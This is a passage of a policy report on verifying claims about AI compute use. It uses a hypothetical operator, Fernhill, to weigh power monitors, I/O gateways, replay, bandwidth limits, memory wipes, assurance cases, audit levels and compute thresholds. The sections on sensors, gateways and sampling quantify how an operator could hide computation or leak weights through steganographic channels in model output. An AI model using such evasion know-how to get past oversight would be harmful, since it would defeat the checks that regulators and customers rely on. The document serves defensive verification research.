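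The lower figures depend on conditions that a verifier can't yet meet. Rerunning the work gives the right energy only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method of observing that speed is ready for use. Without such a method, the bound stays near 1. The last two rows also rest on assumptions about the operator. Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the calculation from one GPU to a whole site.

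Kimpson's monitor caught every hidden episode, even though the bound from power readings is weak, because the monitor uses the detailed shape of the current and the bound uses only total energy. The bound also assumes the operator can reach any combination of values within the measured ranges, including some that may be impossible in practice. In a direct experiment, Kimpson and colleagues matched an honest run's energy while hiding 0.41 of the GPU's capacity. The monitor was tested against only five fixed disguises. A determined operator would probably do better than those disguises, but not as well as the bound allows. For Fernhill, sensors that measure current could support the claim that nothing unusual ran on a GPU, but total energy alone can't show that the GPU stayed within a compute limit.

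### Reading the program instead

A verifier with access to the code could read it and decide whether it trains a model. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is an obstacle to doing this for every possible program. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's results have a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it outputs newly trained weights. Suppose such a checker existed. We could then take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q, discards its results, trains a small model and outputs the weights. The new program outputs trained weights only if Q finishes, so running the checker on it would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

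The theorem doesn't prevent a verifier from accepting only programs that are easy to check. An agreement could require operators to write inference programs in a restricted language with a fixed sequence of operations and no open-ended loops. The weights would be read-only inputs, and the only outputs would be tokens and a cache of limited size. A checker could go through such a program one operation at a time and would always finish. A simpler rule would permit only programs and weights whose hashes are on an approved list.

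The drawback is that the verifier will reject some harmless programs. Fernhill would also need approval for every update to its inference software. The operator still has to show, through attestation or re-execution, that the approved program is the one that ran.

Restricting the language doesn't prevent all the arithmetic used in training, because a gradient can be computed with only multiplications and additions. The limits on output matter more, since a program that can't save new weights can't continue training from them. Proposals for compartmentalised workloads, discussed in the next section, extend these limits to everything that enters or leaves a job.

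Even a verifier who understands the code perfectly can't tell from it how the output will be used. The same program may write letters for a clinic and practice letters for reinforcement learning. The verifier therefore has to decide which activities count as training before choosing how to detect them.

### What counts as training?

Three definitions seem reasonable at first. Training could mean running a backward pass, saving new weights, or storing anything that changes a model's later answers. They agree about ordinary fine-tuning but give different results for other common activities:

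| Activity on Fernhill's GPUs | Runs a backward pass | Saves new weights | Stores something that changes later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing letters that another cluster will train on | No | No | No |
| Adding a follow-up question to a KV cache | No | No | Yes, within one conversation |
| Saving notes about a clinic's preferences | No | No | Yes |
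| Computing gradients to study the model, then deleting them | Yes | No | No |
| Compressing the finished weights | No | Yes | Yes, slightly |

The definition based on backward passes is closest to what physical sensors detect, but it would forbid some harmless research and permit any method that adjusts weights without gradients. The definition based on later answers is far too broad, because every multi-turn conversation would count as training.

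Saving new weights is the best starting point for a rule that separates training from inference, with two changes. Compression should be exempt if it follows a declared procedure that a verifier can repeat. "Weights" should include any learned numbers that a model loads, whatever the developer calls them. For example, a developer can use gradients to adjust a KV cache until the model performs a task better. That cache serves as an adapter, so the rule should treat it as one.

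Stored notes are still hard to classify as training or inference. If Fernhill's assistant records that a clinic prefers short letters, few people would call this training. But an assistant that collects thousands of lessons from its mistakes and consults them before each answer may improve as much as it would from fine-tuning. A rule meant to limit what a model can do should address these notes, perhaps by capping their size or requiring a new evaluation when they grow. Notes about patients also matter for Fernhill's privacy claim, whether or not they count as training.

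Generated training data is a problem mainly for compute limits. Suppose Fernhill's GPUs spend a month writing and scoring practice letters, and a cluster elsewhere spends a day training on them. A limit that counts only the day of weight updates would miss most of the computation behind the new model. The limit could also count generation whenever the output is used for training.

Under these definitions, Fernhill could split its absence claim into two parts. The first is that nobody saved undeclared learned weights on the 256 GPUs, and sensors and code checks on the GPUs can provide evidence for this. The second is that nobody used text from the GPUs to train an undeclared model elsewhere, which depends on what happened to the text after it left the machines.

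## Showing that nothing undeclared was run

A sensor can reveal that something unusual happened on one GPU, but Fernhill's absence claim covers everything that all 256 GPUs did. Even perfect proofs of its declared work can't rule out the nineteen other adapters. The verifier needs complete coverage, which has four parts:

1. All chips are known. The verifier has a full list of the machines that the claim covers.
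2. All traffic is recorded. Nothing enters or leaves those machines except over cables that the verifier monitors.
3. All recorded work is explained. Every recorded output follows from recorded inputs and a declared program.
4. No capacity is left over. The declared work takes up nearly all the computation and memory that the chips can provide.

A gap in one part can hide the whole violation. If Fernhill can plug in an unrecorded cable, perfect records of the other cables don't help. The second and third parts only keep the results of hidden work from getting out, while the fourth limits the hidden work itself.

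For Fernhill, the first part means checking serial numbers and cabling. It is much harder for a country. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Clymer notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets, such as tanks and warheads, had a median error of about 15%, and doubts that the agencies could tell whether a country had moved 5% of its computing power to secret data centres.

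### Recording everything that enters or leaves

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that someone can inspect it later. Taps are an established technology, and the German stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices to monitor its trading network. Two rival governments would struggle to agree on one, though, because either might suspect that the other had built hidden functions into its chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that needs no chip trusted by both sides. It works as follows:

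1. The gateway sits on every link between the cluster and the outside world. It overwrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals as little as possible.
2. Some of the overwritten parts have to be random. Each side commits to a string of bits before seeing the other's, and the gateway writes a 1 wherever the two strings differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result.
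3. The verifier's processor hashes the content of each group of messages and sends the verifier only the hashes.
4. A splitter on that cable gives the prover a copy. The prover recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else went out.
5. The prover's own device resends the hashes at regular times, in case the verifier's processor was signalling through their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the prover didn't change them.

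The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. The prover keeps the messages themselves and has to produce them whenever the verifier challenges a hash.

This takes a lot of storage but not much money. For 100,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Nearly all of the data is labels, because a service that streams its answers adds about 200 bytes of them to each token. At the same rates, Fernhill would need 3.2 petabytes a year, which would cost about €58,000 a year.

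Hashing small messages creates a privacy problem, because the verifier can guess their contents and check each guess against the hash. If a hash covers one token and the data packaged with it is predictable, there are only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many messages at once.

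The check is a bigger problem for Fernhill, which promises not to keep prompts, because a prover that can't produce a challenged message fails. If the clinics kept the records instead, one careless clinic could make Fernhill fail even if it had been honest. As worded, Fernhill's privacy claim conflicts with its claim that nothing undeclared was run, and it would have to weaken one of them, for instance by keeping encrypted records for a stated period.

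Sharing also affects where the gateway goes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that each monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips for inference. Fernhill's 256 GPUs could form one group if the cloud operator stops moving tenants between machines. If another tenant's GPUs sit behind the same gateway, that tenant has to explain its traffic too. Training needs a larger group or extra taps on the much faster internal network.

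The gateway can't remove information hidden in the answers themselves. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information if the verifier's replay tolerates rounding differences. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs at full load could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Fernhill has fewer GPUs, but an adapter is much smaller than a full model. A rank-16 adapter for a model the size of Fernhill's has roughly 40 million weights, or 80 MB at 16 bits each, and could be sent out in about three and a half hours. Bit-exact re-execution, which Cankaya and colleagues demonstrated on single models, would remove most of this capacity for hidden information.

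All of this assumes that data can leave the building only through the cables. A building also emits radio waves and leaks electrical noise through its power lines. According to the working paper, it is realistic to hold such channels below a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leave, while Fernhill's adapter would take about a week.

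### Whose hardware repeats the work

Hashes make later changes to the record detectable, but they don't show what computation produced it. To check this, the verifier picks some hashes at random, the prover supplies the matching messages, and a separate machine repeats the computation. What each side learns depends on who controls that machine.

| Who controls the replay machine | What the verifier can establish | What the prover risks |
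|---|---|---|
| The verifier | Which program and weights produced the output, and whether they were permitted | A leak of weights, training methods or customers' prompts |
| The prover | That some program turns the recorded input into the recorded output | Very little, because the verifier receives only sizes, times and hashes |
| Both, and a third party | A verdict on which all the machines agree | A small leak each time they disagree |

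A strict limit on outgoing data protects large secrets on the verifier's machine but not small ones. A one-page description of a training method is about 2,000 characters, and a patient's letter is no longer, so either could be sent in about 16 seconds at 1,000 bits per second.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes the third option, in which the prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster. All the clusters sit inside the prover's data centre, cut off from outside networks. They receive the same inputs, and a verdict leaves only if all of them produce it. A dishonest machine can still cause a disagreement on purpose, which reveals one bit, so the parties agree in advance how many faults to allow. Each party can also use an ordinary GPU that it doesn't fully trust. A simple device gives the GPU the inputs and compares its output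 with the answer the prover claimed. The device withholds that answer from the GPU so that the GPU can't forge a match.

For a given percentage of false records, the number of random checks needed to find one doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

But even 0.1% may be too much to leave undetected. Over a year, 0.1% of Fernhill's capacity is 93 GPU-days. Its declared training took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, which one GPU running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second completes in six days. Fernhill could therefore train about fifteen more adapters in the undetected 93 GPU-days. Detecting just one extra adapter with 95% probability would take about 46,000 checks, if the share of false records matches the share of hidden computation.

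### Work that comes in small pieces

The verifier can't read a program running on the prover's own hardware, so it can't tell whether the program trains a model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, offers a property, compartmentalisation, that the verifier can check without reading anything. A workload is compartmentalised if it divides into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. The prover commits to the program and its weights beforehand, and they stay frozen.

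Inference fits this description. A token takes at most three bytes, so even a prompt of a million tokens is only 3 MB. Suppose the rule allows each piece 3 MB of input. A training run on a trillion tokens reads 3 TB, a million times the limit. Dividing the run into single steps doesn't help, because each step also needs the state left by the previous one. At 16 bytes per weight, the state of a trillion-weight model is 16 TB, about five million times the limit.

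The paper argues that no frontier training run could pass its checks, even with an algorithm designed to pass them. It doesn't claim this for small runs, but by the same arithmetic, the training state of Fernhill's adapter is about 640 MB, more than 200 times the 3 MB limit, and letters would allow a far lower limit.

The verifier has to choose the pieces carefully. A KV cache for a 7-billion-weight model of a common design takes about half a megabyte per token, so carrying the cache from one question to the next would break the rule. Treating a whole conversation as one piece solves this, because the server can rebuild the cache from the text. The rule also permits Fernhill to write practice letters for a cluster elsewhere, which is ordinary inference. But if the letters were used for reinforcement learning, the model writing them would keep changing, and the verifier would notice a stream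 of new commitments.

### Limits on bandwidth

A cruder method restricts how fast groups of chips can exchange data. GPUs that train a model together have to share gradients, while GPUs that answer customers mostly send text. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights, that each gradient takes one byte, and that a rack of GPUs may send 10 MB per second. Sending the gradients once takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 10⁵ seconds,

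or about 28 hours. If a step normally takes 10 seconds, training becomes 10,000 times slower, and a thousand steps take more than three years.

Text output fits under this limit only if it leaves the rack without the extra data that the service wraps around each token. A rack of 100 GPUs, each writing 2,000 tokens per second, produces at most 0.6 MB of bare tokens per second, but 40 MB per second once the service has wrapped each token separately. The operator would therefore have to add the extra data outside the rack.

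*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference. The engineering company Amodo Design has built a prototype limiter for a single tray of chips. In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the company Lucid Computing estimates that training a secret model with 60 trillion weights, about ten times the size of current frontier models, would take at least 350 times as many GPUs under such limits, or 350 times as long.

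The main objection is that researchers have developed training methods that exchange far less data, often so that they can train over ordinary internet connections. If such a method cuts the traffic a thousandfold, the 28 hours become 100 seconds, and training is ten times slower rather than 10,000 times slower. Nobody knows how well these methods work for the largest models, so the true slowdown is uncertain. The limit wouldn't hinder Fernhill, because one byte for each of the adapter's 40 million weights takes four seconds to send, and a single rack could train the adapter without sending any gradients out.

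### Wiping memory and filling spare capacity

If hidden training has to keep its progress somewhere, the verifier can demand that the operator erase everything at intervals and reload only approved weights. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes first tests of a way to prove that this happened. The verifier sends a short seed, and the machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from it by a long series of hashes. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time to reply. A machine that kept something else in that space would have to recalculate the missing number, so the method is secure if

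q < γ,

where q is the number of hashes the machine can compute before the deadline and γ is the smallest number it needs to recover a missing value. With a deadline of one millisecond, the tested processor could compute 40,900 hashes, and the designers set γ to 65,536.

Building numbers that are this hard to recover is slow. The first layout needed an average of about 2,000 hashes for each place it filled, so filling 130 GiB would take an estimated 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller regions made it much faster. The engineers estimate, from measurements on their own hardware, that filling one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Including 15 TB of disks raises the estimate to over 24 hours, because the test drive slowed sharply after the first 12 GiB. Keeping disks outside the monitored trays would avoid most of the delay.

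Some memory also can't be wiped, since the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expects to get the unwiped memory below 1 GiB, which is too little for a large model but enough for a dozen of Fernhill's adapters. The operator has to wipe all connected devices at the same time, or data could move from one to another. The team hasn't yet worked out how to wipe network switches.

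Between wipes, the verifier wants to know that the chips have no room for other work. Replay can help, because it shows how much computation and memory the declared work needs, and the verifier can compare that with what the chips can do. Other work is hard to rule out when a server generates text in small batches, because much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle even when it can't answer customers any faster. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings can also leave a GPU's whole capacity unaccounted for. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) investigates whether timed calculations and memory tests could reveal how busy a GPU is without relying on the GPU's own reports.

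### Six layers

Each of these tools has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own if fully built.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most detailed view of what a chip did | Needs trust in suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
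| Sensors for power and similar signals, with reruns of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents, and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether accomplices can lie convincingly |
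| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

How much several layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each miss half of all violations for unrelated reasons, only one violation in eight escapes all three. But if the taps, the sensors and the replay clusters all rely on the same guards, an operator who bribes the guards might defeat all three, and the verifier would have little more protection than one layer gives. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are valuable partly because they don't depend on the equipment in the building. They can also reveal a data centre that the verifier didn't know about.

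Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If everyone who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 300 participants has a 95% chance of being exposed, compared with about 2% for two engineers training an adapter. A government that threatens its staff could lower everyone's chance of reporting at once, so Baker and colleagues also discuss how to protect whistleblowers from the state. They want reporting channels to be narrow and confidential, because verification can itself expose secrets and concentrate power.

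### Are the tools ready?

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), however, finds that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances, and some of them with existing hardware. The two assessments are compatible, because a narrow agreement may need much less than proof that nothing undeclared ran anywhere.

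Clymer makes the most specific sceptical case. Clymer expected inference monitoring to slow training substantially only if the monitoring met at least one of three thresholds, and knew of no demonstration that had met any of them.

| Clymer's threshold | Nearest result |
|---|---|
| Declared work accounts for more than 95% of computation or memory | No full demonstration |
| A memory wipe every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes without disks |
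| Less than 0.01% of output can carry hidden data | About 0.5% with replay that tolerates rounding; exact replay could do better |

The wipes would have to be roughly ten times faster, and the tolerant replay about fifty times stricter. In a later edit, Clymer was more optimistic, writing that developers could build these measures at short notice and would probably have prototypes of some within months. Exact replay looks closest to ready because the arithmetic already repeats bit for bit in tests, but a commercial service also sends out timestamps, error messages and other data that no model computed. Clymer also warns that the thresholds apply to today's training methods. Developers might need a year or more to get around them, but much less if AI systems were rapidly inventing new algorithms.

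A hostile test would be the most useful new evidence. Cankaya and colleagues say a representative demonstration needs only one inference server, one gateway and one server for replay, and they estimate that developing it would take a small engineering team a few months. An independent team could then take full control of the inference server, run an undeclared job and try to get the result out. The amount that got out could be compared with Clymer's 0.01%.

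## How much evidence a verification claim needs

If a hostile test goes well and Fernhill tells its clinics that an independent party has verified its service, the clinics still learn very little. They can't tell from that statement whether the verifier reran 300 letters last month or only read Fernhill's description of its servers.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants US agencies that buy AI systems to ask which constraints were checked, by what method, and with what uncertainty. These questions are a good start, but a result from January may no longer hold in February, and a check that assumes an honest operator doesn't help a clinic that doesn't trust Fernhill. A complete claim has seven parts, including a threat model, which lists who might cheat and what they could do.

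| Part of the claim | A version that the clinics could use |
|---|---|
| Exact property | At least 99% of letters came from the evaluated model, with the evaluated instructions and rule for choosing tokens |
| System and version | The build whose hash is in the laboratory's report |
| Period | 1 to 31 January |
| Threat model | Fernhill may lie, but the laboratory doesn't, and the two don't collude |
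| Trusted computing base | The laboratory's staff and servers, the hash function and the public beacon |
| Error rates | If more than 1% of letters came from something else, the check misses this at most 5% of the time; it rejects honest work less than 1% of the time |
| Who can repeat the check | Anyone with the weights, the records and the same type of GPU |

### An assurance case for the identity claim

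An assurance case sets out a claim and the argument, evidence and assumptions behind it, so that a reviewer can attack each part separately. Engineers have long written them about the safety of systems such as railways and nuclear plants.

Fernhill's clinics request 10,000 letters a day, or 310,000 in January. The laboratory draws 300 of them at random and reruns them under the recorded conditions, and every one matches bit for bit. If 1% of the letters had come from another model, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The full case for the claim in the table then looks like this:

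| Step in the argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory evaluated this exact build | A signed report with the hashes of the weights, adapter, instructions and server software | The laboratory hashed the files it tested |
| Fernhill committed to every letter it sent | A Merkle root for each day, in which clinics can look up their own letters | Enough clinics look |
| Fernhill couldn't predict the draw | A public beacon, read after the last root was final | Nobody controls the beacon |
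| The evaluated build wrote the 300 letters | Exact reruns | The clinics handed over the real prompts |
| The 300 letters represent the other 309,700 | None | Fernhill treats all clinics alike |

The last step is the weakest because prompts contain patients' details, and many clinics may refuse to give them to a laboratory. Suppose 40% agree. Fernhill knows which clinics these are and could serve the evaluated model only to them. Rerunning a larger sample of 3,000 letters would lower the limit from 1% to 0.1% for the clinics that take part, but would provide no evidence about the others.

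Fernhill could fix this by requiring every clinic to keep its prompts for a month and release any that the beacon selects. It could also use cryptographic proofs, which a clinic can check without showing its prompt to anyone. Hardware attestation would also cover all requests, but it would add the chip's maker to the trusted computing base. The case would have looked complete without the last row, because every other step has evidence. A reviewer should therefore look for missing steps before judging the listed ones.

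### One false alarm on 100,000 GPUs

Error rates that look small in an experiment can be unworkable on a large cluster. Kimpson's current-sensing monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. If that rate carried over to 100,000 GPUs, the verifier would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour.

If dismissing each one took ten minutes, about 1,900 inspectors would have to work at the same time, day and night. Fernhill's 256 GPUs would produce 29 an hour, or about 4,200 in the six days one GPU would need to train an extra adapter.

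The rate may not carry over to the large cluster, because the GPU in the experiment was idle most of the time. It is also based on a single event, which by the usual statistical test is compatible with anything from about 290 to 63,000 false alarms an hour on that cluster.

A stricter threshold would reduce the number of false alarms, but the verifier would have to show that it had worked. One false alarm a day across the cluster means one per GPU every 274 years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the verifier needs about 820 GPU-years of permitted work without a false alarm. The cluster could supply that in three days, but the verifier would have to know that nobody ran undeclared training during those days, which is the claim the monitor is meant to support.

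Large training runs occupy many GPUs at once, so a more practical solution is for the verifier to investigate only when several GPUs raise an alarm together, for example at least four of the eight in a server within the same minute. Each GPU has a 1 in 528 chance of a false alarm in any minute. If these false alarms are independent, they would trigger an investigation somewhere in the cluster about once every two months.

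But this rule would miss an adapter trained on one GPU. False alarms also may not be independent, since a software update or a cooling fault could affect every GPU in a server at once. The verifier could keep the sensitive rule for single GPUs and handle its alarms automatically, for example by rerunning the declared work from the minutes in question. People would then have to investigate only the cases in which the rerun failed.

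### Combining evidence

Independence matters just as much when a verifier combines different methods. Let s be the probability that a part shared by all the methods fails, in which case they all miss a violation. If the shared part works, let each of n methods miss the violation with probability q, independently of the others. All of them miss it with probability

s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

If each of three methods misses 10% of violations and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of violations escape all three. If half of each method's misses instead come from a component they all share, that component misses 5% of violations (s), the rest of each method misses about 5.3% of the remainder (q), and just over 5% escape all three. That is about fifty times the rate for independent methods, and adding a fourth method that relies on the same component would barely reduce it.

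Two verification methods can depend on the same component, which is easy to overlook because the description of either method may not mention it. One attack on a protected processor could defeat both its attestation report and a rerun inside it. A signed training record and a signed log of GPU hours add little to each other if the cloud operator holds both keys. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends combining approaches that rely on different trust assumptions and fail in different ways. For Fernhill, combining reruns by the laboratory with attestation by the chip is better than combining two kinds of attestation.

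Requiring several checks also makes honest companies fail more often. If Fernhill has to pass three independent checks and each wrongly rejects 4% of honest work, it will fail at least one about 12% of the time even when its work is honest. Accepting any two passes out of three would bring this below 0.5%, but a cheat would then have to defeat only two checks. It is better to choose the rule before the results are in, because a company that has just failed a check can always find a reason to discount it.

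### Four levels of audit

Most customers will never read an assurance case, so they need a summary of how strong its evidence is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies with the most advanced models.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of tests through an API, plus the company's written statements | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
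| AAL-2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, including repeated evaluations, samples of logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models, with continuous monitoring and a cryptographically supported account of compute | Compromised monitoring equipment or hardware, and collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
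| AAL-4, very high | Hardware attestation, unannounced inspections, several independent teams and rewards for whistleblowers | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's word for most things. For example, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a dangerous ability, but that result depends as much on the tests as on the model. AAL-2 is the lowest level that supports an identity claim, because the auditor has to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

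An absence claim needs AAL-3 or AAL-4. The example conclusion for AAL-3 rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed size. Fernhill's adapter took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, far below any threshold meant for the most advanced models, so ruling out nineteen undeclared adapters would require AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but they show who could afford such audits. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, Fernhill pays about $4.5 million a year for its 256 GPUs. An AAL-1 audit would add 7–13% to that. An AAL-4 audit could cost as much as the machines.

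An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. If Fernhill replaced its adapter on 20 January, the assurance case above would cover the month only up to that date.

### Why estimates of training compute are weak evidence

Laws often use training compute to decide which developers need closer scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A since-revoked US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Neither attaches any duty to inference compute.

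Under the EU's rule, the evidence starts with the developer, which has to notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold. The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total. One counts the operations that the model's architecture requires, which for a typical language model leads to the 6ND formula. The other uses the hardware:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation.

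Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. If 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, C is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The developer can look up all four numbers, but an outsider has to guess most of them. If each guess may be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the product may be wrong by a factor of 5. The true figure in this example could then be from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the estimate wouldn't establish whether the model was above either threshold.

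Such guesses matter because developers publish little. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* presents figures from the research group Epoch AI, which takes them from developers where it can and otherwise estimates them, for instance from details of the hardware and its use. In December 2026 Our World in Data noted that about half of the 1,102 models had no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

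Two days later, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders' estimates tend to err in the same direction, averaging them won't remove the error. These estimates probably rely on similar assumptions about how large a leading company's training runs must be, which makes them another example of methods that are not fully independent.

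A company's total spending is easier to observe, but it sets only a loose upper limit on the size of any one run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that spending. The rest could pay for serving customers, experiments or a much larger run.

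Anthropic's correction is also a company's own statement, and a fairly loose one. It covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest ones could have taken more than 10²⁶. The figure "fewer than 10²⁶" also doesn't establish whether a model exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

There is some reason to believe Anthropic's claim that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has also recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most developers'. But a regulator enforcing a limit would want the training records.

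Even a perfect measurement of compute might not identify the models that matter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, but had a far larger effect per operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defends it as a first filter, partly because cloud providers can check a customer's usage without learning the customer's secrets.

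That works well for Fernhill. If it rents H100s, its 256 GPUs can perform about 8 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in a year at full speed. Adding the 6.3 × 10²³ operations used to train the base model still leaves the total below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The cloud operator's invoices would therefore be enough to show that a year's 16-bit training on these machines couldn't have crossed the threshold, without anyone inspecting the training itself.

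### What regulators accept as evidence

The rules that existed or were under discussion in December 2026 differ mostly in who produces the evidence.

| Rule | Evidence and who supplies it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | The developer's own estimate and notification; the Commission can request more | In force |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer's safety framework and incident reports | Enacted |
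| White House accord | Findings of an auditor that the developer hires | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by independent verification organisations | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations by independent verification organisations, with government approval before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |

The state laws focus on transparency, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under the White House accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if no checks have been done.

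*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards, while SAFE would require models to meet government standards. Evaluators under SAFE would test models before internal as well as public use, but most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

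These evaluations would measure what a model can do. Alone, they couldn't show that the company later runs the same model, so a regulator would still need evidence for something like Fernhill's identity claim. SAFE would also let the government require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or on inputs to development such as computing power. Enforcing a limit on inputs would require something close to an absence claim about all the company's chips, and testing a finished model provides no evidence for that claim.

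### Which tools are ready for deployed models

In September 2026 Ansari rated how ready twenty mechanisms for governing inference were, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rating | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens for each request; limiting request rates; reporting the results of evaluations |
| Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | 2 | Attested inference in protected hardware |
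| Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs; a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring power for each request |

"Deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, which doesn't guarantee that an outsider can trust the result. For example, providers can report evaluations today, but none offers results that an outsider can verify cryptographically, so outsiders have to trust the provider's report. Most mechanisms that would remove the need for this trust are rated lower.

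Ansari also rated each of the twenty mechanisms against users, deployers, developers and people who retrain a model, at three levels of resources. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources. Only three were even partly effective against a deployer with the resources of a state, and the other seventeen were inadequate. A regulator who read only the first result would be far too confident that these mechanisms could verify compliance with a treaty.

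The ratings involve judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious about the other two. The rating for zero-knowledge proofs now looks too pessimistic. Since FlashProve appeared in November, proving a small random sample of answers looks like an engineering problem rather than a decade of research.

### How light can the evidence be?

Strong evidence costs money and exposes secrets. An AAL-3 auditor would see every model's internals and the training data, which in Fernhill's case means patients' letters. An auditor who searched the company's servers for stored prompts might read some. Tools can reduce this conflict between evidence and secrecy. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of the non-profit OpenMined discussed audits that don't require the developer to hand over its model or the auditor to reveal its tests. According to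 the workshop's summary, the coarse readings of power sensors can also be an advantage between rival countries, because they reveal less.

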